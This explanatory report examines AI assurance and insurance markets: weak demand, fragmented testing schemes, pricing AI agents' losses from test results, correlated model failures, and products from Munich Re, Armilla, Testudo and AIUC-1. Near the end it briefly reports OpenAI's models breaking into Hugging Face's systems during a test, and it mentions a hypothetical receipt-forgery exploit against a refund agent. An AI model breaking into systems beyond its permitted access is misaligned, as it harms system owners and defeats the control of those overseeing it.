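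The report identifies three drivers of demand: commercial incentive, regulation and liability. The retailer might buy an independent assessment to win customers, to meet a legal requirement, or to defend itself if somebody sues. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarises the report's explanation of why none of the three is yet strong enough. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and would benefit from more assurance, and a colleague took part in the workshop. There are five barriers:

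- Many companies, particularly outside finance and healthcare, don't have a clear idea of what could go wrong with their AI.
- Companies that do understand the risks may not know that independent assurance exists.
- Regulation is developing unevenly across jurisdictions, so companies wait to see what it will require.
- Developers worry about giving outsiders access to their models and documents.
- Developers already have their own testing teams.

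Delayed regulation makes fragmentation partly self-sustaining. Companies put off buying assurance until the rules are clearer, so assessors have few customers and little money to spend on agreeing on a common method.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* names two further problems, coordination failure and positive externalities (benefits to people who haven't paid for them). Suppose a common test for refund agents would cost £2 million a year to maintain and would save £1,000 on each assessment. If 100 testing firms each carry out ten assessments a year, the total saving is £1 million, which is less than the test costs. If demand grows tenfold, the saving rises to £10 million and the test is worth maintaining. But each firm saves only £100,000, so none will pay the £2 million alone, and someone still has to organise shared funding.

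The evidence fairly consistently suggests that demand is weak, but none of it is precise. DSIT estimated that British spending on AI assurance fell short of possible demand by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. At a workshop that Pratt's organisation co-hosted in Glasgow in March 2026, 52% of attendees called low demand one of the biggest gaps in the field, though many of them presumably work in AI assurance and would like more customers. techUK reports that demand is growing, but it could still be low.

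What customers want matters as much as how many there are. The DRCF's providers said reputation was the main reason clients came to them, although new laws were becoming more important. A company that mainly wants to look responsible needs a badge that people recognise, and has much less reason to pay for testing that measures a failure rate others can compare with a competitor's.

### What Partnership on AI recommends

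When governments buy, Partnership on AI wants them to favour suppliers with independent assurance and, as the market matures, to make it a condition of bidding. It also recommends registers of where organisations use AI, systems for reporting incidents, and standard documentation, because visible failures make buyers more interested in preventing them. It suggests making companies more aware of AI risks, and says policymakers may need to act more directly to give assessors access to systems. Insurers could offer better terms to customers who obtain independent assurance, but Partnership on AI does not regard insurance as a ready-made solution, because insurers are waiting for better ways to measure AI risk.

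A legal safe harbour is the most contested option. SB 813 originally proposed to protect developers from some lawsuits if independent panels had approved their models. Partnership on AI accepts that this would give developers a real incentive, but questions whether a blanket exemption would divide the risk fairly between developers and the public while evaluation methods are immature. The objection is strong because an approved model could still fail and leave the injured person without compensation. MLex (2026) reported in June that SB 813's author was amending it to work alongside another bill on standards for third-party assessments.

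Of the 76 Glasgow attendees who responded, 46% chose legislation as a promising way to increase demand and 41% chose registers and incident reporting, a difference of about four people. Insurance and safe harbours were less popular.

Most of these measures would increase demand without necessarily making schemes more alike. If 50 government agencies required assurance and each wrote its own questionnaire, assessors would have plenty of work, but a supplier to all of them would have to answer 50 sets of questions. Public purchasing would help convergence much more if the agencies agreed to accept the same evidence.

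### What a shared specification could fix

A shared specification would define common terms, testing methods and reporting rules. It would help with some causes of fragmentation far more than others.

| Cause | What the specification could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Different laws and buyers | Assessors could collect much of the evidence once | Each authority's or buyer's own decision |
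| Different terms | Reports could use the same definitions | Each industry's everyday vocabulary |
| Unsettled methods | Readers could see why two results differ | Doubt about which method predicts real failures |
| Fast-changing AI | Its authors could revise the tests more often than the definitions | Some delay, and results that go out of date |
| Limited access | Everyone would know what evidence a claim requires | A developer's freedom to refuse |
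| Commercial test suites | Firms could report results in one format and keep their questions private | Competition over whose method to adopt |
| Weak demand | One result could be useful to several buyers | The need for someone to pay first |

The largest gain would probably come from sharing evidence between legal regimes. If the auditor of a hiring tool records how many people in each group applied and how many the tool shortlisted, an assessor elsewhere can calculate whatever ratio the local law uses. The assessor couldn't do this with a report that contained only the words "passed bias audit." Lupo and colleagues' most useful proposal is to separate the mechanics of a test from the policy checklist it serves, so the same test can support different rules. ACCA and EY similarly urge policymakers to endorse standards compatible with those of other countries, which would reduce the cost of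 assessments.

Common definitions would be the easiest part to agree on, but they would achieve little by themselves. Two testers can define "wrong payment" the same way and still find different error rates because one had the logs and the other had only the chat window.

Weak demand is probably the most important practical obstacle, since paying customers would finance better methods and give developers a reason to open their systems. But even with strong demand, laws would still differ, so a specification designed to produce one verdict for every regulator would almost certainly fail.

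### The case for variety

Some differences between schemes are worth keeping. Participants in the UK government's 2022 study, *Industry temperature check*, said that the right technique depends on the sector, the use, the level of risk, the law and the stage of a system's life. Industries can also have very different needs. *Barriers and enablers to effective AI assurance*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists lack of awareness of available standards as a high-priority problem in finance and a medium-priority one for self-driving vehicles, but doesn't list it for recruitment. Some of the DRCF's providers also thought that standards for particular uses would matter more than broad AI frameworks.

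The right test also depends on where a system is used. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) lists diversity among the acute challenges for AI assurance in the Global South. Suppose a retailer in Nairobi deploys a refund agent whose customers mix Swahili and English in the same message and receive refunds by mobile money. A test built from American customers' emails could produce a precise, repeatable error rate that is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail the Nairobi customers.

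A different objection is that agreement may come too early. The UK government considered certifying the processes that assurance firms use, such as bias audits, but decided that the market wasn't ready. It warned that certification could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. It also pointed to Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval under that scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost.

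Replacing a test is expensive once buyers have written it into contracts and assessors have trained staff to run it. If the industry had settled on a test of single chatbot replies before companies began connecting models to payment systems, an agent that issues refunds could have earned a certificate without anyone checking whether it paid the right person. That certificate might have been worse than none, because buyers would have stopped looking for such errors.

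Different tests can also catch different faults. Suppose each of two tests misses 40% of agents with a certain weakness. If their misses are independent, only 16% of those agents get past both. If two assessors use the same test and get the same result, 40% get through. Real tests are rarely independent, so the benefit will usually be smaller, but a single universal test would remove it.

These arguments apply mainly to requiring one set of tests or one pass mark. They are much weaker against common definitions and full reporting, which make poor methods easier to spot. Variety also does not always cover the risks that matter. techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail* criticises one-size-fits-all frameworks, but also frameworks that mirror the expertise of the team that wrote them. A security team and a fairness team may both work carefully and still miss a security breach that makes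 a hiring tool biased.

### How to tell useful variety from waste

A repeated assessment is worth paying for if it finds enough that the earlier one missed:

probability of finding a new serious fault × loss avoided > cost of the repeat

Suppose the retailer pays $40,000 for a second assessment of its refund agent, and each serious fault it finds would have cost $500,000. If one in ten second assessments finds a new serious fault, the expected benefit is $50,000, more than the assessment costs. If only one in 50 does, the expected benefit is $10,000, and the retailer would have done better to give its new customer or insurer the first assessor's evidence.

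DSIT's figures cover the size of the market and the DRCF's interviews cover providers' opinions, but neither measures how often companies pay to have the same claim checked again, or what the repeat checks find. A study could collect reports from companies that have had the same system assessed several times, and record the cost and staff time, which questions overlapped, and how many serious faults only the later assessments found. It would need to separate out systems that had changed between assessments, because a fault in a new version doesn't mean the first assessor missed it.

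Researchers could also give several assessors the same unchanged system, the same access and the same claim to check. If the assessors found different real faults, there would be reason to keep several methods. If they found the same faults but reported them in ways that buyers couldn't compare, the variety would be mostly waste. To learn whether industries need their own tests, researchers could check whether a test designed for hospitals predicts failures there better than a general test does. If it doesn't, the hospital version adds cost without providing better information.

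## What must a test tell an underwriter?

For an underwriter, a test is worth paying for if its result can change the price or terms of a policy. An underwriter can use a failure rate this way only after several further steps, and most of the figures for those steps come from outside the test.

### From a failure rate to an expected loss

The refund agent wrongly paid 0.3% of requests in its retest. To estimate the financial loss from this rate, an underwriter has to estimate how often the agent will fail with real customers, how many of those failures will cost the retailer money, and how much they will cost. In this example, half the wrong payments cause no lasting loss because staff reverse them or the customer sends the goods back anyway.

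| Step | Refund agent | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 200,000 | The retailer's logs |
| Failure rate in testing | 0.3% | The performance evaluation |
| Failure rate in use | 0.3%, if the test was realistic | A sample of live decisions, after launch |
| Share of failures that become losses | 50% | The retailer's accounts |
| Average loss | $80 | The retailer's accounts |

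expected annual loss = decisions per year × failure rate in use × share that become losses × average loss

For the refund agent, this is 200,000 × 0.003 × 0.5 × $80, or $24,000 a year.

The test's confidence interval of 0.14% to 0.65% implies an expected loss of about $11,000 to $52,000. A test of 20,000 decisions with the same failure rate would narrow that range to about $19,000 to $31,000. If a cautious underwriter charges for the top of the range, the bigger test is worth up to $21,000 a year to the retailer.

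These ranges cover only sampling error. Nobody tested the 50% share or the $80 average loss. If the share could be anywhere from 30% to 70% and the average loss from $60 to $100, the extremes together give an expected loss of about $5,000 to $91,000. Customers may also behave differently once the agent is live. If they learn that it is generous and the failure rate doubles, the expected loss doubles too. At this point the underwriter would learn more from three months of the retailer's refund accounts than from another thousand test requests.

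The underwriter also needs to check the number of decisions. Insurers usually estimate a customer's exposure from its revenue or size, but Trout and colleagues would rather measure how much the customer uses AI, for instance by counting calls to the model. The refund agent's expected loss is 12 cents per decision. If the retailer moves its telephone customers to the agent and the volume triples, the expected loss rises to $72,000, though the retailer's revenue may hardly have changed.

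### The loss that a routine test misses

The figures so far cover only ordinary mistakes. In an invented rare event, someone discovers a style of forged receipt that reliably fools the agent and sells the method online. Strangers collect 10,000 refunds of $200 before the retailer notices, a loss of $2 million. If this has a 1% chance of happening each year, it adds 0.01 × $2,000,000, or $20,000, to the expected annual loss, bringing it to $44,000.

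The routine test can't measure that $20,000 because it used past requests from ordinary customers. The agent could have made no mistakes on them and still been open to the forgery. A red team might find the weakness, but it couldn't measure the 1%, which is a judgement because it also depends on how many criminals are looking, how fast they share what they find, and how soon the retailer looks at the refund totals. At 3%, the rare event would cost $60,000 a year on average, more than the top of the range for ordinary mistakes.

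Insurers already treat these kinds of loss separately. A white paper by the Cyber Industry Steering Group distinguishes "attritional" losses, which are small, frequent and predictable, from large losses, which are rare and volatile, and puts correlated catastrophes in a third category. The refund agent's ordinary mistakes are attritional. If they really do cost $24,000 a year on average and are independent, the actual total will be within about $3,000 of that in most years. The exploit costs $2 million in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

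Testing can help more with the size of the rare loss than with its probability. Suppose the payment software stops all unapproved refunds once they reach $50,000 in a day, and staff investigate within two days. The exploit could then cost at most $100,000, and its expected cost would fall from $20,000 to no more than $1,000. A tester can check in an afternoon whether the cap works, and for this policy that check could be more valuable than the whole performance evaluation.

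The policy's terms make the rare loss matter even more. An insurer normally pays only the part of a loss above a deductible, up to a limit. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, build this into their pricing formula:

payment before any further sharing of the loss = the smaller of (loss − deductible) and the policy limit, or zero if the loss is below the deductible

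With a $10,000 deductible on each loss and a high enough limit, the insurer pays nothing for separate $80 mistakes. It pays $1.99 million if the exploit happens, an expected cost of $19,900. Almost all of the insurer's expected cost therefore comes from the exploit, which the routine test left out.

Even this depends on the policy's wording. If the policy treats every forged refund as a separate loss, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If 300 ordinary losses all came from one outdated returns policy, and the insurance policy counts them as one loss, the insurer pays $14,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should state which factors make several errors count as one loss, such as coming from the same bad dataset. A tester can help by recording the cause of each failure as well as the number of failures.

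### Gallagher Re's objection

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, doubts that current evaluations are fit for underwriting. In its June 2026 report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, Ed Pocock, the firm's global head of cyber security, argues that insurers need to understand how models behave in practice and that benchmarking methods must change significantly to support this. In *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026), he lists insurers' three concerns: how models fail, how often, and whether many could fail together.

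Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises the report's five criticisms. A model with a high score can still invent facts or make inconsistent decisions. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike. Current methods don't measure whether failures could affect many policyholders at once. The inputs a deployed system might receive are practically unlimited, so fixed safeguards can't cover them all.

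The report adds that the best scores on some well-known benchmarks are now too close together to separate good risks from bad. One model scored about 98% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. An insurer choosing between two applicants whose agents both use top models would learn almost nothing from such scores.

These criticisms are right about public benchmarks, but most of them don't apply to the refund test, which measured one installed system on real customers' requests. According to Mixides, Gallagher Re recommends very similar testing, with realistic inputs, adversarial scenarios and continued monitoring as models change, and with measurements of how often a system invents facts and how stable its decisions are. The fourth criticism does apply, because testing one retailer's agent doesn't show whether other agents would fail on the same day.

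The report also discusses models that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Pocock concludes that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Insurers would then charge extra to cover their uncertainty. In the refund example, they could charge $52,000 for a loss that is probably nearer $24,000.

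This objection is too strong as a general rule. A retailer must have access to the model its refund agent runs on, so it can usually have a tester examine the finished system without seeing inside the model. The objection holds if the developer's terms forbid outside testing. It also matters for cyber insurance, where a policyholder can be harmed by a powerful model it has never used. Even there, insurers have some information. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and, as Risk & Insurance reports, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed comparably on the same cyberattack tests.

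Sudden changes in access may be a bigger problem for ordinary business policies. Trout and colleagues point out that if a developer withdraws a widely used model, many companies' risks change at once. The retailer would have to switch to another model mid-policy, and the 0.3% would describe the agent it used before the switch.

### Test results as "quasi-actuarial" data

Insurers usually set prices using actuarial tables, which summarise how often past losses happened. Trout and colleagues propose using performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial" data until such tables exist for AI agents. A test also lists failures and how often they happened, but it draws them from simulated work instead of past claims.

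They see two advantages in testing apart from speed. A test is specific to one system, while an insurer relying on an industry average would charge the same for two agents built on one model, even if only one had sensible permissions. A test also examines the system as it is now, while past claims may come from models that nobody still uses.

Their outline of a price multiplies the expected loss by further factors:

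premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the $24,000. Suppose the underwriter takes off 10% because ordinary software enforces the refund limit, makes no adjustment for retail, adds 30% for accumulation risk, and wants a 10% profit margin. The premium is $24,000 × 0.9 × 1 × 1.3 ÷ 0.9, or $31,200.

The formula is only schematic, but it has a practical weakness because it multiplies the accumulation charge by the ordinary expected loss. If the retailer halves its ordinary mistakes, the whole premium halves, although the exploit is as likely and as costly as before. If the agent made no ordinary mistakes, the premium would be zero. An underwriter should estimate the rare losses separately and add them to the ordinary expected loss, as in the $44,000 calculation.

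Insurers have priced a new technology with few claims before. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, and that a later study found this roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. The insurers' success suggests that expert judgement can partly make up for a lack of claims. But reactors changed more slowly than AI agents do. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing, deploying and learning from a system takes about 50 years for a nuclear plant and about eight months for an AI agent.

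### Do test scores predict losses?

The quasi-actuarial argument assumes that systems with better test results go on to cause smaller losses. This could be checked, but no published study appears to have linked AI systems' test scores to their later insurance claims. There is good reason to expect some connection, since an agent that wrongly pays 5% of requests will almost certainly lose more than it would if it wrongly paid 0.3%. Nobody knows how strong the connection is across different systems, or whether it extends to rare losses.

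The indirect evidence on general benchmarks is discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict a system's real-world behavior. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, similarly notes that halving a model's toxicity score, a proxy for harm, doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

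Tests seem to work better for some kinds of failure than for others. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that their scores varied with how the testers ran them. The benchmarks measured concrete harms as intended, but did much worse where the right answer depended on context or values. This is mildly encouraging for the refund test, because a wrong payment is a concrete failure. An underwriter should put less trust in a score for "fairness" or "appropriate advice".

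Xu and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to derive a price from an agent's behaviour. Their method uses the trace, a record of each action the agent took. Fixed rules score each action, partly on whether it can be undone. The method then combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy terms to estimate an insured loss. The customer's assets matter because deleting a file costs nothing if it is in a test folder but could cost millions if it holds a bank's payment records.

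In a simulated portfolio, charging every user of a product the same price gave an average pricing error of $17,700 per task, and this method reduced it to $569. The small error is weak evidence about real losses, because the team's own rules also generated the losses that the prices had to match. On 5,000 real records of coding agents at work, the risk score ranked a run that went wrong above one that didn't only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

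Xu and colleagues say they used simulated losses because closed claim histories for AI agents "do not yet exist". They based the size of losses on scenarios and public incidents, and present their results as a guide to which pricing methods work better, not as final rates. In an audit, experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

Trout and colleagues studied real incidents more directly, but without test scores for individual systems. They built one index of publicly known AI incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Benchmark scores improved during that time, but users also gained experience and many other things changed, so the decline can't show that a system with a better score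 is a better risk. Trout and colleagues also consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

The missing study could follow an example from cyber insurance. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) compared outside scans of companies' computer security with insurers' losses, and found that the scans could help reduce losses relative to premiums. For AI, an insurer could record each customer's test results when a policy starts and compare them with claims a year later.

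That would work fairly quickly for ordinary mistakes, because each customer has hundreds. Rare events are much harder. Suppose agents that resist a red team have a 0.5% yearly chance of a $2 million exploit, and agents that don't have a 1% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a study would need to follow about 4,700 agents in each group for a year. Few insurers will have that many AI customers soon, so most would have to pool their data.

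### Why claims history ages quickly

Even a large collection of claims would become outdated faster than insurers are used to. The length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so a two-year-old claim dates from when agents could handle tasks only about one sixty-fourth as long. Lawsuits add further delay, because many settle months or years after the incident.

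Relying on old claims can also lead an insurer to expect too many losses and set aside too little for the largest ones. If the fall in incidents per unit of use is real, an insurer that still used the 2023 rate in 2025 would have overestimated the 2025 rate about fivefold. Meanwhile, the worst losses seem to be growing. Trout and colleagues contrast a 2022 incident in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company says false statements by Google's AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

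Figures for the size of losses stay useful for longer than figures for their frequency, because the cost of replacing a lost payment or notifying customers of a data leak doesn't change much when a new model comes out. So it makes sense to estimate severity mainly from claims and frequency mainly from recent tests. This works less well for new kinds of harm, where the size of a typical loss is also unknown.

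### Many customers, few models

Accumulation risk is especially serious for rare, large losses like the exploit. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a refund agent and a 1% chance per year of losing $2 million to such an exploit.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the case in which a shared fault hits everyone. However many customers the insurer adds, the standard deviation of its average loss (a measure of how far a year typically falls from the average) can't drop below

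√(q(1 − q)) × (average loss in a year with the fault − average loss in a year without it)

where q is the yearly probability of the fault. For the refund agents, this is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $2 million, or about $199,000 per retailer. If the exploits were independent, covering 1,000 retailers would reduce it to about $6,300. The shared fault leaves it at $199,000, as if the insurer had only one customer.

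Real portfolios are somewhere in between, but probably not close to independence. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. If the 1,000 retailers were split equally between three models with independent faults, the standard deviation would still be about $115,000. Adding customers from other industries might not reduce the risk. In a March 2026 report covered by Reinsurance News, Gallagher Re warned that a fault in a widely used model could cause claims in several sectors at the same time.

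Different models don't fail independently either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Buying the most accurate model may therefore reduce each retailer's own risk but increase the insurer's accumulation risk.

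The same team looked at hiring, where shared errors could lead to legal claims. They had 20 models rate real CVs for real job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants may have been weak, but a model's mistaken prejudice against a strong candidate could lead to complaints against many employers at once.

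Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, found a similar pattern in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). Models trained on the same data tended to make errors on the same cases, especially when their designs were similar. The researchers used small datasets and did not try to make the models as accurate as possible, so their exact correlations are a poor guide to today's commercial systems.

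*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put seven language models through 64 simulated trading situations, a setup closer to how agents work. More capable models made more closely correlated errors, and the correlation was high enough that even an unlimited number of models would have left about half the variance of a single model. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

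None of these studies measured insurance claims. Two models that give the same wrong answer to an exam question can cause two losses only if the same difficult case reaches both retailers using them. A criminal who sells a method for forging receipts makes that happen. Ordinary mistakes are less likely to coincide, because each retailer has its own customers and returns policy.

Several things also make a simultaneous failure less likely than the market shares suggest. Trout and colleagues note that each large developer offers several families of models, that most application developers keep a backup with another supplier, and that developers patch known weaknesses quickly. The backup helps mainly with outages, because the retailer can switch within minutes if the main model stops responding but may not notice for weeks if it starts paying doubtful claims.

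Outages show how large a shared loss can become. *Gallagher Re creates digital risk unit as AI reshapes accumulation* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the CrowdStrike outage, caused by a security company's faulty software, cost Fortune 500 companies up to $5.4 billion, of which only a fraction was insured. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) gives an estimate of $5 billion to $15 billion for a November 2025 outage at another technology provider. Insurers can at least date an outage and count the companies affected. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that shared model failures don't fit the usual treatment of disasters such as hurricanes, which have an external trigger and a physical strength that insurers can measure.

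For now, insurers mostly limit this risk with low policy limits and exclusions for failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues consider these blunt but effective. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the retailer to pay, and the insurer and retailer may argue about whether the model or the retailer's instructions caused the loss. Settling that requires logs, and perhaps running the same request through the model without those instructions to see if it still fails.

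Testing could reduce some of the uncertainty if insurers compared results across customers. An insurer could try the same 1,000 forged documents on every refund agent it covers. Suppose two agents each accept 30 of them, or 3%. If their weaknesses were unrelated, about one forgery would fool both. If 20 fool both, then two-thirds of the forgeries that fool one agent also fool the other, and the insurer should treat the retailers using them as much closer to one large risk than to two small ones.

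## How do insurers that test AI systems do it today?

Munich Re, Armilla, AIUC and Testudo all sell insurance that expressly covers AI losses, but each relies on different evidence.

| Company | Main evidence | What makes the policy pay |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | How the developer built and tested the model, and how much its results vary | A measured result misses an agreed target |
| Armilla | Its own evaluation of the customer's system | The system underperforms, invents answers, makes other errors or breaks regulations |
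| AIUC | A certificate that requires repeated tests | The agent causes a covered harm, such as a data leak |
| Testudo | Records of lawsuits over AI | Somebody brings a legal claim against the policyholder |

Much of the information below about the last three companies comes from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Fathom, which wants governments to license independent verifiers of AI, sponsored the research, so the paper's case for verification needs more caution than its descriptions of products.

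### Munich Re's performance guarantee

Since 2018, Munich Re has offered insurance called aiSure, which pays when a model makes unexpected errors in daily use. Unlike a liability policy, it pays even if nobody has a claim against the policyholder.

One version of Munich Re's insurance is for companies that sell AI. The seller promises to compensate its customers if the AI performs worse than an agreed level, and Munich Re covers the compensation. Munich Re argues that this guarantee can spare the seller a long trial with each new customer.

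According to Emerj, Munich Re assesses how the developer built the model and whether its test procedure is statistically sound. It then estimates the probability of each possible result on the metric.

Suppose the vendor of a refund agent guarantees that the agent will wrongly pay no more than 0.5% of requests. At the end of the year, two employees check 5,000 random decisions, and the policy pays $100,000 if they find more than 25 wrong payments. The insurer thinks the agent will probably do as well as it did in testing, but might do worse:

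| True rate of wrong payments | Insurer's probability for that rate | Chance of more than 25 in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, as in the test | 80% | 0.6% |
| 0.4% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.6% | 5% | 79% |

chance of paying = (0.80 × 0.006) + (0.15 × 0.11) + (0.05 × 0.79) ≈ 6%

The expected payment is therefore about $6,000. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from the 5% chance that the agent is twice as bad in use as it was in the test. A larger test wouldn't show how likely that is, which is presumably why Munich Re examines the developer's methods as well as the test scores.

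Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re, offers up to €15 million of this cover. Its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that it sets the threshold separately for each risk, based on the model and the seller's guarantee. An episode of the podcast Data Science Conversations lists guarantees of 100% accuracy for finding faults in solar panels and 99.9% performance for preventing card fraud. The definition of the metric matters as much as the number, because a system that approves every card payment is 99.9% accurate if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent.

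Banks and other companies can also insure AI that they use themselves. In an example from Munich Re, a mortgage lender replaces its property valuers with its own model. Munich Re reviews the model, then pays for losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. This condition could be harder to apply than a fixed threshold, because somebody has to decide afterwards what a valuer would have done.

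Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses. It therefore fits the refund agent's ordinary mistakes, most of which would fall below the deductible of a liability policy. But if the forged receipts also fool the two employees who check the sample, all 10,000 fraudulent refunds count as correct and the AI policy pays nothing.

### Armilla and Testudo

Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that arranges and prices policies on behalf of insurers. Two syndicates at Lloyd's of London, Chaucer and Axis Capital, back its policies, which cover up to $25 million per customer.

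Armilla's approach is the most direct of the four, since the firm that evaluates the system also prices the risk. It can choose tests that help it estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. But CSIS doesn't explain how Armilla decides that a system has underperformed, and this could easily cause a dispute. Suppose the refund agent made six wrong payments in 2,000 decisions when the policy began and makes 12 in another 2,000 a year later. The error rate has doubled, but if the agent hadn't changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. The policy therefore has to specify a sample size and a margin as well as a starting score.

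Testudo launched its product in January 2026 with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It sells to medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. Its policies are claims-made, meaning they cover legal claims brought while the policy is in force.

Lawsuits provide information that no test of a refund agent can, such as which failures lead people to sue and what a settlement costs. They are much less useful for comparing an insurer's customers, because they don't show how often a particular retailer's agent fails.

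The trend in lawsuits is also easy to misread. CSIS cites an estimate by Wolfe Research that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. But if the use of AI grew by about 350% a year, as Trout and colleagues estimate, lawsuits per unit of use fell by almost half, though this comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. The amounts at stake range so widely, from C$812 for the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement, that an average would be nearly useless for pricing a furniture retailer's insurance.

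### What most insurers do

These four are a small part of the market. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports Trout and colleagues' finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent cover. The insurers behind those policies mostly know little about the AI they cover. The Lloyd's Market Association found in a mid-2025 survey, quoted by CSIS, that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI.

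Some insurers have begun to ask customers how they govern their AI. Beazley's underwriters, for example, require customers to answer structured questions about it as a condition of cover. Such questions take little effort to ask and can expose a company that has put nobody in charge of its AI. But the answers, like a management certificate, don't show how often an AI agent makes errors.

Other insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. CSIS counts more than 60 American insurance groups that have applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions. It cites a report by The Information that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April 2026. The 80% refers to requests, not policies, and an insurer with approval can choose not to use the exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

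The broadest exclusion that CSIS describes, from W.R. Berkley, removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a bookcase collapses on a customer, and her lawyer alleges that the retailer used AI to write the assembly instructions. Under this exclusion, the insurer could refuse the claim even if a person wrote the instructions. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

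The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover through definitions and application questions as well as exclusions. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, a review of the incident advised security chiefs to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does.

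Some insurers, however, are adding cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL has covered certain generative AI losses since 2024, including those from regulatory violations, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a retailer that rents its model might not qualify.

### AIUC-1

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC started in 2025 with a plan to combine a standard, audits and insurance, and to charge less for safer systems. The standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents. The version of 15 July 2026, which AIUC submitted to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 requirements in six groups.

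| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| B. Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection |
| C. Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Have a plan for invented answers that cost customers money |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

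Six of the 51 requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. These tests cover attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, risks the company has defined, invented answers, and tool calls. Most of the other requirements are about safeguards, policies and records. The core evidence for the two requirements on society is the model developer's own test results.

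Each requirement lists controls that a company should have and often others that it may add. Some requirements are themselves optional, including one to flag high-risk outputs for human review and one to let users pause or stop the system. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that staff should be able to pause an agent and that somebody should test whether this works. A buyer who wants to be able to pause or stop the system would therefore need to check whether the vendor's certificate included that optional requirement.

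The vendor supplies evidence and chooses an auditor that AIUC has accredited. The auditor assesses the controls and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, an American audit firm, describes the same division of work. It was the first auditor AIUC accredited, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. The audit is annual and the tests are quarterly. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest test results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

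One of the standard's quarterly revisions, in January 2026, clarified some requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026).

### From a control to a decision

Two of the four reliability requirements deal with tool calls. D003 requires safeguards against unauthorised ones, and D004 requires outside tests of them.

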